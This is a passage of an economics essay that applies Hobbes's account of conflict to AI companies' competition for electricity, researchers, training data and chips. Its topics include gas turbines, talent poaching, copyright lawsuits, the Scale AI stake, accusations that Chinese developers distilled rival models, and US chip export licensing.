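Other developers are avoiding the queue by generating their own electricity, mostly from gas. The Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) counts 177 GW of planned gas capacity for this purpose in the United States. The IEA expects far less, 15 to 27 GW of gas plants on data centre sites worldwide by 2030. In April, only about a fifth of the US projects it tracked by satellite had begun clearing land or building.

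A developer that brings its own power plant no longer competes with households in PJM's auction, which is what the market monitor wants. But it still competes with utilities for gas turbines. Orders for turbines rose by 70% in 2025, and manufacturers are struggling to keep up, so a utility building a plant for its ordinary customers may have to wait behind a data centre.

Private plants also need more turbines for the same amount of computing. On a large grid, hundreds of power stations back each other up, and PJM expects a reserve of about 15% to be enough in 2028/29. A site that depends on its own generators has to cover every breakdown and sudden swing in load itself. The IEA estimates that it needs 30% to 70% more capacity than its demand, or up to 1.7 GW for a 1 GW data centre. If turbines are scarce, leaving the grid makes the shortage worse. A developer that paid for a new plant and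 connected it to the grid would need fewer turbines, but would have to rejoin the queue for a grid connection.

High turbine prices should eventually lead to more factories, as high chip prices have. For now, the companies with the most money are buying first. Anthropic recently agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of heavy-duty gas generators, according to the Better Data Center Project.

The group also estimates that on-site gas will supply about a quarter of the capacity Anthropic has contracted at known sites. About 80% of that would come from simple-cycle turbines and engines, which developers can install quickly. These waste exhaust heat that a combined-cycle plant uses to make more electricity, so they burn more fuel and pollute more per unit of power.

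Including grid power, the group estimates that Anthropic's electricity use will cause emissions of 17 to 38 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent in 2028. Its middle estimate of 32 million tonnes is slightly more than California's power stations together emitted in 2024. The group assumes that coal and gas plants will meet nearly all of the new demand on the grid, which is plausible in the short run but would be too pessimistic if Anthropic paid for new wind or solar farms.

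Unlike carbon dioxide, which spreads around the world, the nitrogen oxides from a turbine mostly affect people who live nearby. These residents can't bid against the developer for clean air, and cheaper grid electricity doesn't compensate them for living next to a power station. They depend on the regulators who issue air permits to protect them, and a developer in a hurry has a strong incentive to build where those permits are easy to get.

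## Applying the test to researchers

Unlike chips and electricity, researchers choose who they work for. Hobbes mentions people as prizes, but only as captives. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* (Standard Ebooks text), those who attack for gain use violence "to make themselves masters of other men's persons", and of their families and cattle.

A company that hires a rival's researcher does not become anyone's master. She can turn the offer down, use it to get a rise, go back to her old employer a few months later or leave both to start a company. Unlike the land that Hobbes's people fight over, she gains from the competition, because rival bids raise her pay.

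A job offer, however large, is therefore a poor analogy for invasion. An employer that stops its staff from leaving is closer to Hobbes's invader, because it takes away their choice.

Companies want the same people. Mediafax, a Romanian news agency, relays an estimate that only a few hundred people in the world can build frontier systems. *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a report on the Chinese talent market by 智能涌现, quotes a headhunter who puts the number who can lead large-scale pre-training in China at 200. Two rivals can share a data centre, but they can't employ the same researcher at once. However, much of what they pay for is knowledge, which a researcher can take to a new employer without the old one losing it.

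### The poaching contest of 2025

Meta "fired the starting pistol", according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*. In June 2025 it bought a large stake in Scale AI, a training-data company, and put Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of its AI work. In July Mark Zuckerberg announced Meta Superintelligence Labs, a new division for building AI far more capable than people. It hired eight OpenAI researchers in two weeks, according to 钟 (2026) in *硅谷砸钱、中国跨界，AI 人才战打到具身智能*. Others came from Google DeepMind, Apple and Anthropic. Zuckerberg invited candidates to his homes and, according to 智能涌现, made soup himself for an OpenAI researcher he wanted to hire.

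In a memo to staff, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, compared the hiring to a burglary. The comparison implies that the researchers were OpenAI's property, although all eight had agreed to go.

The pay figures from that summer vary widely in quality, and the firmest come from documents. OpenAI's financial records show that its roughly 4,000 employees received an average of $1.5 million each in stock in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation reported by Antena 3. That is about $6 billion in all. Mediafax cites documents that put Wang's pay at a $1 million salary, bonuses in the millions, and stock worth $100 million to $150 million over five years.

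Other figures come from press reports. The best known is a package of more than $200 million for Ruoming Pang, who had led Apple's work on AI models. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Hires AI Researcher that Meta Poached from Apple* (2026) reports that the money was spread over several years and depended on him meeting milestones. 钟 repeats reports of up to $300 million over four years for the top researchers.

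The most famous figure comes from Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who claimed that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of up to $100 million, according to NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab*. Meta's chief technology officer and researchers who had supposedly received such offers denied it. Both sides could be partly right, because a signing bonus is usually paid on arrival, while most of a large package is stock paid out over several years.

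Employers also use stock to keep people, which makes leaving more expensive without forbidding it. In March 2026, Apple was reported to have given many of its hardware designers shares worth $200,000 to $400,000, which vest (become theirs to keep) over four years. If the shares vest evenly, a designer with $400,000 who leaves after one year gives up $300,000, so a rival has to offer about that much extra to tempt her.

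A company can also hire a start-up's leaders and researchers together without fully buying the start-up. In 2024 Google did this with Character.AI, Microsoft with Inflection and Amazon with Adept, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI adds Google Gemini co-lead as competition for AI talent intensifies* (2026). Google paid about $2.7 billion in the Character.AI deal, mainly to bring back Noam Shazeer, one of the inventors of the transformer. In 2025 it reportedly made a $2.4 billion deal to hire the chief executive of Windsurf, which makes programming tools.

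Such deals can remove a competitor much as a merger would. 钟 reports that the US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2025 that they might be unfair competition, and that the Justice Department then investigated Google's arrangement with Character.AI.

### What became of the recruits

Many of Meta's recruits soon left. Ethan Knight moved to OpenAI within weeks. Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Pang followed after seven months. He had reportedly told colleagues he was happy at Meta. Andrew Tulloch, one of the highest-paid people in the industry, stayed until September 2026. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that he delayed leaving until Meta launched its Muse models.

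Google kept Shazeer for less than two years before he joined OpenAI in June 2026. Google had also hired a team of his colleagues with its $2.7 billion, so only part of the sum was for him. In the same month John Jumper, who won a Nobel prize for his work at Google DeepMind, left for Anthropic.

Meta was a little like Hobbes's invader, who is soon in danger from another invader, but Meta could start hiring again. In August 2026 it recruited Luke Metz, who had left OpenAI in 2024 to join the start-up Thinking Machines and returned earlier in 2026 (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*).

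Thinking Machines offers better evidence on whether particular researchers are vital to a company. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded it with a small group of well-known researchers. Meta hired five members of the founding team, including Tulloch, and OpenAI hired others. By July 2026 the company had lost four co-founders in a year, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). Yet it hired a new technology chief from Meta, and its staff had more than quadrupled to about 130 by the time Joshua Gross left for Meta in 2026. But it had raised $2 billion, and a start-up with less money might not have survived.

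Money does not determine where people choose to work. A report by the data company SignalFire, which 钟 cites, found that engineers were eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as in the other direction. But Dario Amodei warned Anthropic staff that a growing number of recruits were coming for the money rather than the mission.

### China's market in 2026

ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) cites a count by the Chinese outlet Tech Planet that more than 100 senior engineers and executives left the country's leading internet companies over the past year. Annual packages for elite specialists reached 20 million yuan ($2.78 million), and 智能涌现 writes that a few people on each company's model team receive more than 100 million yuan. Doctoral interns in core areas can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, about half their average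 monthly pay two years earlier.

Late in 2025 one large company offered engineers at AI model start-ups triple their salaries, and the start-ups had to raise pay to around 10 million yuan to keep them. Much of this extra money is a transfer from companies to engineers.

ByteDance lost nearly 70 technical specialists from Seed, the team that builds its foundation models. ChinaTechNews places these departures in the past year, but 智能涌现 dates them to 2025, so they may predate most of the 2026 moves. About 30 went to Tencent and a smaller group to Alibaba. Other former ByteDance leaders founded start-ups, mostly outside the crowded general-model market. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of the best-known Chinese developers, have lost far fewer people.

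ByteDance responded with a 35% larger bonus budget and special shares for its AI staff. An employee told 智能涌现 that in core research areas Seed keeps two teams of similar ability, so that if a competitor hires one entire team, the other can carry on. The second team may have good ideas of its own, but part of the spending on it resembles what Skaperdas's countries spend on arms to protect what they already have.

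One account in the same report matches what Hobbes called envy. Someone at a large Chinese company said that his team had listed the ten most important people at a competitor and approached each of them. The team encouraged those who would not change employers to start their own companies, and offered to find them investors. Helping them do so brings the team no new staff, so the only sure benefit is the competitor's loss. The account comes from one anonymous person, who may have been boasting. If it is accurate, it is closer to Hobbes's idea of hindering a competitor than anything known about the cloud companies' memory orders.

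### Who gains when a researcher moves

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher earns 3 and her work is worth 8 to her employer. A rival then hires her for 6. The result depends on how much she can do for the rival.

| | Her work is worth 10 to the rival | Her work is worth 5 to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Old employer | −5 | −5 |
| Researcher | +3 | +3 |
| Rival | +4 | −1 |
| Total | +2 | −3 |

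In the first case the move is positive-sum, although her old employer suffers. In the second case the rival pays her more than she produces for it, which makes sense only if it hopes she will produce more later or wants to weaken her old employer.

The table leaves out know-how. If she brings methods that save the rival 4 in experiments, the total gain in the first case rises from 2 to 6. The old employer can still use the methods, but it may lose customers if the rival's model improves. Those customers benefit from having two good models to choose from.

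It also leaves out people who never bid. According to 钟, The Atlantic counted more than 80 professors who left American universities for Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic in recent years. Some of them would have trained the next generation of researchers. Ordinary companies lose out as well. TechTarget's *How big tech AI talent poaching affects the AI talent wars* quotes a technology chief who says that jobs that once took two or three months to fill now take four to six or more, and that many projects have stalled for lack of staff.

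High pay should eventually bring in more researchers, just as high chip prices fund new factories, but a doctorate takes years. Some employers are already paying for training. The Business Times' *Quant firms are racing to fund PhDs, build labs* describes trading firms that compete with AI developers for mathematicians and physicists. First-year packages for people with relevant doctorates typically range from $450,000 to $650,000. One of these firms, G-Research, funds 43 doctoral students at eight British universities and does not expect them to join the firm afterwards. It wants to be better known among future recruits, but other employers can hire the same people.

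### Whether know-how travels with people

Chinese researchers use "recipe" to mean a model's size, the mix of its training data, the order of its training steps and the tricks that make them work. Much of this knowledge comes from failed experiments that nobody publishes. 智能涌现 estimates that one complete experiment can cost tens of millions of yuan in compute, or even more than 100 million, so hiring someone who remembers what failed may be cheaper than repeating the experiments.

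The report gives the example of Zhou Chang, who worked on pre-training at Alibaba before joining ByteDance in the second half of 2024. He quickly improved its models for images and video, which became the basis of its popular video generator, Seedance. Another researcher moved from Zhipu to Moonshot and worked on the kind of programming skill Zhipu was known for. Some know-how leaks before anyone changes jobs, because candidates describe their team's methods in interviews.

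These accounts are plausible, but headhunters make money when researchers change jobs, so they have a strong incentive to make recruits sound decisive. A company that hires a star usually also gives him more compute and staff, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed himself.

One long-standing explanation of Silicon Valley's success is that engineers who change jobs carry ideas from company to company. California makes this easier because its courts have long refused to enforce most non-compete clauses, in which employees promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. A reasonable defence of these clauses is that a company may spend less on experiments if a rival can get the results by hiring one person. Yet OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California and spend enormous sums on research without that protection. This is evidence that the clauses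 are unnecessary, though not proof, since the region also has strong universities and plenty of investors.

Trade-secret law restricts researchers less than a non-compete clause does. It lets a researcher change jobs and use her general skill, but not take confidential files or pass on specific secrets. Waymo, the self-driving car company that began inside Google, sued Uber in 2017 after Uber bought a start-up founded by a former Google engineer. Waymo accused the engineer of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before he left. Uber settled in 2018 by giving Waymo Uber shares worth about $245 million.

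A remembered recipe is harder for a court to deal with than a folder of files, because the court has to decide where skill ends and a secret begins. Kelsey Szamet, an employment lawyer, told TechTarget that companies are now enforcing confidentiality duties and trade-secret protections more aggressively, especially against people who worked on important projects. A company that thinks a rival has stolen from it can therefore appeal to a common power, the courts, but it could also threaten to sue just to frighten its staff into staying.

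### Peace between employers

Employers could end the bidding by agreeing not to recruit one another's staff. In 2010 the US Justice Department accused Adobe, Apple, Google, Intel, Intuit and Pixar of agreeing not to cold-call each other's employees. The companies settled and agreed to stop. Apple, Google, Intel and Adobe later paid $415 million to settle a lawsuit on behalf of about 64,000 workers, or roughly $6,500 each before legal fees.

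For the employers this was a sensible truce, like two rivals in Tullock's contest agreeing to spend 5 each instead of 25. But much of what employers spend on poaching goes to workers as pay. In the first column of the table above, a truce keeps the researcher at a salary of 3 in a job where she produces 8 instead of 10. The old employer is 5 better off, while she and the rival lose 7 between them. Employers accept the truce because each expects to be the old employer about as often as the rival, and on average they save more in pay than they lose in useful hires, but workers get no such compensation.

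Hobbes wanted a government to keep the peace, but here the government broke up a truce between employers because it harmed workers who had no part in making it. Competition law protects workers' freedom to leave, and an agreement that quietly takes that freedom away is closer to mastering "other men's persons" than any of Meta's offers.

### Why one country's share can fall while its numbers grow

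Governments want researchers too. *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, a study from the Carnegie Endowment's China centre, tracks people whose papers were accepted at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The share working in China rose from 27.1% in 2022 to 40.6% in 2025, while the share in the United States fell from 46.4% to 34.2%, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. China seems to have gained researchers that America lost.

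But shares add up to 100%, so one country's share can rise only if another's falls, even when every country has more researchers than before. The conference had 25,677 authors in 2025. For 2022, MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, which explains an earlier edition of the study, gives a sample of 867 authors on 186 of the 2,671 papers. At that rate of about 4.7 authors per paper, the 2022 conference had some 12,450 authors.

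| | 2022 (estimate) | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All authors | 12,450 | 25,677 |
| Working in the United States | 5,800 | 8,800 |
| Working in China | 3,400 | 10,400 |

The American number grew by about half while the American share fell by 12 percentage points. China's number roughly tripled. The 2022 estimate is rough because MacroPolo's sample had a 7% margin of error and multiplying by papers counts anyone with two papers twice. Neither problem is large enough to turn the American increase into a fall.

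The counts can also mislead. NeurIPS accepted more than twice as many papers in 2025 as in 2022, so a 2025 author may be less exceptional than a 2022 author. If only the world's best thousand researchers matter, their number is fixed and shares are the right measure.

More researchers are still moving to the United States than leaving it. Carnegie Endowment counts a net gain of 2,145 researchers there in 2025 and a net loss of 1,729 for China. But more Chinese graduates now stay at home. Of researchers who took their first degree in China, 69% now work there, up from 57%. Most of those already in America have stayed. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 Chinese researchers who were at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still in the country and ten had returned to China, according to KrASIA's *Chinese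 AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*.

A few prominent researchers have returned to China. Wu Yonghui left Google DeepMind in 2025 to run Seed, and Yao Shunyu left OpenAI for Tencent, according to VietTimes' *Doanh nghiệp Trung Quốc tung đãi ngộ gì*. Chinese companies also recruit in California. 世界新聞網's *中企在美搶AI頂尖人才 開出薪水「高50%」* relays a report in which a person familiar with Seed said the team will try to offer 50% more than OpenAI or Anthropic. Many researchers still prefer American companies because they want to work on the most advanced models and have a life outside work.

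The Carnegie Endowment says more Chinese graduates are staying at home, probably because China's AI industry has more jobs for them and American visa rules have become stricter. The new jobs give graduates more choice, but the visa rules limit it, since a researcher who cannot get a visa cannot take up a higher offer from a company in the United States.

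## Applying the test to training data

Training data fails Hobbes's condition at the second question because all the parties can enjoy it at once. Any number of companies can train on the same newspaper article, and the newspaper still has it afterwards, whereas a researcher can work for only one company at a time. Hobbes's rule is that people should use such a good in common. Yet copyright owners have filed more than a hundred lawsuits against AI companies in the United States, and the American and Chinese governments are exchanging threats over who may learn from whose models.

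Most of these disputes are about things that come with the data and that only one side can have, such as a reader's visit, an expert's working hours or a lead over competitors. The parties also disagree about who should pay for the texts to be written in the first place.

### What companies gain by sharing data, and why they hoard it

*Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* (Jones and Tonetti, 2020) models an economy in which many companies can use the same data. Their 2019 working paper gives the example of software that helps doctors recognise skin cancer. Each hospital can train the software on its own patients' images, or every hospital can train it on the images from all the hospitals.

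Suppose ten hospitals have 100,000 images each. If they pool their images, each can use a million and none has fewer than before. The two economists estimate from published tests of image recognition that errors fall as a power of the number of images, with an average exponent of about 0.08. Ten times the images would then cut errors by about 17%, so software that made 1,000 mistakes a year would make about 830.

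Companies may still refuse to share, because the data would also help competitors trying to replace them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company lets a competitor train on its records. The competitor improves its product and earns 8 more. The owner loses 12, because some customers leave and it must cut prices to keep the rest. Customers gain 14 from better and cheaper products, so the combined gain is 10. But the competitor will pay at most 8 for the data and the owner wants at least 12, so they make no deal. The customers could make up the difference, but they have no practical way to pool their money.

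In the working paper's numerical example, companies that own data sell only 13% of it, though selling 56% would be best for society even after allowing for people's dislike of losing privacy. This hoarding leaves people about 7% worse off than they could be. If consumers own the data instead, they sell 49% of it and the loss is under 1%. A ban on data sales does far more damage, because each company then learns only from its own customers. These figures illustrate the model rather than measure a real economy, and they depend heavily on how much sooner a company loses its market if it sells its data. The economists admit this is one of the things they know least about.

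The CGO, an American research centre, objects that the conclusions depend on how Jones and Tonetti define data and rivalry. The objection has some merit, because a data set may be worth less to its owner once competitors have it too, even though using it does not wear it out. The model also treats data as a by-product of people using a product. That describes a chatbot's conversations much better than a newspaper's articles, which the newspaper has to pay reporters to write.

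### Who gets the reader

Developers collect text from the public web with crawlers, programs that visit pages and copy them. Copying doesn't change the pages, but a chatbot trained on them may answer a question that would otherwise have sent someone to the publisher's site. The two companies can therefore both use an article while competing for a visit that only one of them can get.

Court filings in The New York Times's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft give some idea of the effect. Digiday's *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense* reports that Microsoft found users clicked through to The New York Times and the Daily News 83% to 93% less often from its Copilot chatbot than from its ordinary search engine. The head of ChatGPT wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from products that are "largely substitutive". The publishers' lawyers chose these passages, and a low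 click rate does not measure how many people would otherwise have opened the article. Still, the true loss is unlikely to be small.

A Microsoft director saw a danger to the developers too. In a memo quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft director called AI scraping ‘the largest theft of labor’*, he called it unusual that "an end-product threatens the economic foundations of its essential suppliers". Like Hobbes's farmers, publishers that cannot earn a living from new articles will produce fewer, leaving developers with less to train on.

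A publisher can post a file on its site asking crawlers to stay away, which works only if they comply. It can also refuse requests that seem to come from crawlers, or put its articles behind a paywall. A publisher that can shut crawlers out can charge developers for access. But most publishers have little to bargain with, since a developer that loses one newspaper can usually find coverage of the same events in another. Blocking also doesn't affect articles that a developer has already copied.

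The Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI argues sites that did not opt out gave it an implied licence to read their pages with Browse, ChatGPT's tool for visiting live web pages. The publishers deny giving any such licence, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

### What the courts have decided

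Copyright is an unusually clear example of Hobbes's view that the sovereign creates property, since only the law can make a published text belong to one person. American law also allows some copying without permission, under the fair use doctrine. Judges weigh four factors, and in AI cases they mostly argue about whether training serves a new purpose and whether it damages the market for the original.

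ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI companies in United States* (2025) counted 65 lawsuits in December 2025. The site's count had reached 138 by 29 August 2026.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a judge ruled in June 2025 that Anthropic could train on books it had acquired lawfully. He compared training to people reading books and later writing something new. But he refused to excuse Anthropic for downloading millions of books from pirate libraries and keeping them. Sher Tremonte's *A $1.5 Billion Warning* (2026) explains that the pirated copies displaced sales, since Anthropic could have bought the books.

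Anthropic settled with the authors for $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 works, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026). The sum is large for a copyright case but only a little more than one month of the rent Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX for chips.

Two days after the *Bartz* decision, another California judge ruled for Meta in a lawsuit by thirteen authors. He found too little evidence that Meta's models would harm the market for their books, but warned that authors with better evidence of "market dilution" might win. The plaintiffs are now pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded pirated copies.

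The first appeals court to rule on fair use in AI training ruled against the developer. ROSS Intelligence wanted to build a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. After Thomson Reuters refused it a licence, ROSS trained on material that a third party had built from Westlaw's summaries of court decisions. In September 2026 the Third Circuit held that this was not fair use. National Law Review's *First Federal Appellate Fair Use Ruling on AI Training* quotes the court's reply to the argument that ROSS had to copy: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying." ROSS could have trained on the court decisions themselves, which are free. The court's distinction between necessity and ease is close to Hobbes's distinction between what a person needs and what he merely wants.

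Thomson Reuters hoarded its data, as companies do in Jones and Tonetti's model, and the court upheld its right to do so. Judges disagree about whether a lost licence fee counts as harm. The Third Circuit counted it, while the judge in Meta's case did not. His view is logical, because an owner is entitled to a fee only if the copier needed permission, which is the question before the court. But if developers regularly pay for the same kind of material, it is harder to argue that copying it without paying does the owner no harm.

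The Third Circuit distinguished ROSS's tool from generative AI, which writes new text, so courts may still treat chatbots differently. The largest pending case combines suits by The New York Times, the Authors Guild and others against OpenAI and Microsoft in Manhattan. In September both sides asked Judge Sidney Stein to rule without a trial, and the Trump administration told him that training is "extraordinarily" transformative, according to Arab News' *OpenAI, Microsoft executives’ quotes on AI training threaten copyright defense*. Hendrix (2026) reported in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* on 11 November that Stein had accepted 56 briefs from outside parties and had yet to rule. The plaintiffs' supporters include publishers, film and television writers and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. Library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights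 group, support the companies.

The New York Times had spent more than $28 million fighting AI companies in court by July, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026). That is a heavy cost, but litigation is still a peaceful way to fight by Hobbes's standard.

### Licensed archives

Many owners prefer to sell. David Buttle, who founded a coalition of publishers that license their work, told Digiday that seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Amazon and Meta, have signed deals "covering the same content and uses". He has an interest in showing that such content has a market price, but the deals also make economic sense. If an archive is worth 10 to each of three developers, a publisher that licenses it to all three can earn up to 30. A developer that wanted exclusive rights would have to pay more than that for the same text.

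An exclusive licence is therefore stronger evidence of envy than a large order for chips, because the buyer pays extra only to keep the data from others. The buyer may still have a commercial reason, such as offering customers something they cannot get elsewhere, and some owners insist on a single buyer because they fear leaks.

Licensing could also hurt parties that have no say in the deal. If the courts decide that everyone must pay for training data, the largest developers can afford it most easily, while a start-up or a university may have to train on less. The rule that protects authors may therefore also shield large developers from smaller competitors.

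### Experts' time and Meta's stake in Scale AI

Developers also pay doctors, programmers, scientists and others to write problems, grade answers and label examples. An hour that a physicist spends on one company's problems is unavailable to other companies, so developers compete for these people much as they compete for researchers. The finished problems are not rival, since two developers could split the cost of a set and both train on it, but each would probably rather keep its own set secret. If so, they wastefully pay experts twice for similar work.

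Scale AI organised this work for all the major developers. Meta bought 49% of the company for $14.3 billion in June 2025. The stake carried no voting rights, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025), and Scale said it would remain independent.

Scale AI's customers remained worried. Google, the largest, had planned to spend up to $200 million with Scale, according to *Google Plans To Cut Ties With Scale AI*, but began talking to Scale's competitors about moving the work. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft and xAI were also looking to pull back. OpenAI's finance chief first indicated that the company would keep working with Scale, but about a week after the deal it was phasing out that work.

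The customers feared that Meta would learn what they were doing. The problems a developer orders reveal what it is trying to teach its next model, even if nobody copies the answers. Hobbes would call the motive distrust, since they left to protect themselves and had nothing to gain from Scale's losses. They were able to leave because other companies could recruit the same kinds of experts. The purchase probably lost Scale a good deal of business. If Meta hoped to cut its rivals off from expert work, it failed, but it more likely wanted to hire Scale's founder and gain a closer supplier.

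### What users type

A chatbot's owner sees what its users ask, which answers they accept and where they give up. Other companies could learn from the same conversations, but the owner can keep them private. This gives it an advantage that may grow, because a better product attracts more users, who produce more data.

Jones and Tonetti's model suggests that the effect is modest. Under their central assumption about how much data matters, a company that hires 10% more staff produces about 10.7% more, with the extra 0.7% coming from the data. The highest estimate they cite, from studies of tasks such as speech recognition and translation, would raise the total to about 16% if productivity rises in step with falling error rates. So a company with more users would pull ahead, but its lead would be limited. The model's figures come from the economy as a whole, though, and conversations may matter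 more to a chatbot than data does to the average business.

Developers mostly compete for this data by trying to make a product people prefer, which is emulation in Hobbes's sense. People can use several chatbots, so one company can gain without another losing. Users also have a claim to the data, and privacy complicates any plan to share it. The newspapers suing OpenAI want ChatGPT's logs as evidence and accuse the company of hiding what it holds. OpenAI says it limits what it hands over to protect its users. This argument also helps its defence, but the users did not agree to let the newspapers' lawyers read their conversations.

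### Training on a rival's answers

Distillation means training one model on the answers of another, usually stronger, model. Developers routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accepts the method as generally legitimate. The dispute is over distilling a competitor's model. Most leading developers of closed models forbid this, according to *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026).

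The first developer keeps its model, data and staff but loses part of its lead. Whether the lead is itself what developers are competing for is a separate question. The first developer also spends some chip time answering the distiller's queries. That time is rival, though a distiller with a paid account pays for at least some of it.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. In September the NSA, the FBI and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused six Chinese developers of distillation, calling it "the core — not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy (Caixin Global, 2026). Anthropic attributed a further 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026).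 At the end of September OpenAI accused Moonshot of widely distilling its models, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

Four of the companies did not immediately reply to a request for comment, according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). China's Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless, described distillation as common practice and said American companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. In the longer version of the statement in Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation*, the ministry also accused American developers of abusing their dominance by restricting where people may use their products. Claude is not available in China, so a Chinese developer cannot simply buy access there.

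The reply about common practice does not address the fake accounts. If the allegations are true, the developers got by deception what the owner had refused to sell them, and Hobbes called force and fraud the two cardinal virtues of war. But outsiders cannot easily check the evidence, because Anthropic both counts the exchanges and decides who was behind them. When American officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model in July, researchers pointed to a lack of evidence (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

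The figures do not show how much distillation helped. If an exchange averages 1,000 tokens, Alibaba's alleged total would be about 150 billion tokens. That is much less than the trillions developers use in pre-training, but far more than they need for fine-tuning. Distillation could therefore have helped Chinese developers a good deal without being central to their work. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99%. If that is right and Chinese models keep improving as quickly as before, the agencies' claim will look exaggerated.

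American developers are making much the same complaint about Chinese companies that publishers make about American developers. OpenAI told a congressional committee in February that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on the work of American developers, and The New York Times accuses OpenAI of trying to "free-ride" on its journalism. Much of the text that OpenAI copied was on the open web, while the Chinese companies allegedly used false accounts. But in both disputes, copying does not use up the good, and its maker loses money it expected to earn.

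The publishers can take their complaint to a judge whose ruling binds both sides. Anthropic can close accounts and sue in American courts, but no court has authority over both governments, and each government supports its own companies. China has promised "resolute countermeasures" if the United States acts against its developers, though the two countries have also agreed to hold talks on AI. Of all the disputes over data, the one between the United States and China comes closest to what Hobbes described, even though both sides could use what they are fighting over.

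## Applying the test to chip exports between the United States and China

Nvidia wants to sell chips to Chinese companies that want to buy them. Both sides would gain, as Anthropic and SpaceX did from their lease, but the United States government forbids many of the sales.

The buyers have even commented on the terms. According to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026), the US Commerce Department showed Nvidia its planned conditions for exporting the H200, one of the company's more powerful chips, early in 2026. Nvidia passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested changes, and Nvidia's top lawyer then explained the Chinese companies' position to officials. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the changes. The department says its agencies have long discussed proposed conditions with applicants.

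Hobbes, who wanted the sovereign to control foreign trade, would probably have approved of export controls. A common power over Nvidia stops the sales, but there is no common power over the American and Chinese governments. The five questions therefore have different answers for the companies, which want chips, and for the governments, which want an advantage over each other.

### From the October 2022 controls to the H200 rule

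The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses exports, first restricted sales of advanced computing chips and chipmaking equipment to China on 7 October 2022. A year later, its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the performance limits. Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to stay within them.

US export policy changed direction several times in 2025. In January the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into tiers and limited the chips that many of them could buy. The Trump administration banned exports of the H20 in April and said in May that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. In August President Trump said that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chips sold to China in exchange for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves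 to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). In December he approved sales of the H200, with a 25% fee.

On 15 January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security began deciding case by case whether to license sales to China of the H200 and chips of similar or lower performance. Until then it had presumed that it would refuse. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the exporter must certify that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers and that the chips are not for military use. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of each shipment. China's total purchases of a chip may not exceed half of what American customers have bought, measured in processing power.

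### What the licences allowed

On 19 November 2026 Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the government's licensing records. BIS had approved 879,868 chips from Nvidia and AMD by 11 May, about a quarter of the more than 3.4 million the companies had asked to sell. According to the Associated Press's *Treasury Secretary Says No Further Restrictions are Needed for Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026), the approvals included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD. The Pentagon has identified all four as having ties to the Chinese military. ByteDance could buy about 75,000 chips from each supplier, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026).

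Few of these chips reached China. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that by May about ten companies had permission to buy the H200 but had received none, and that a Commerce official told the committee in July that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, even where it already had approval.

### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

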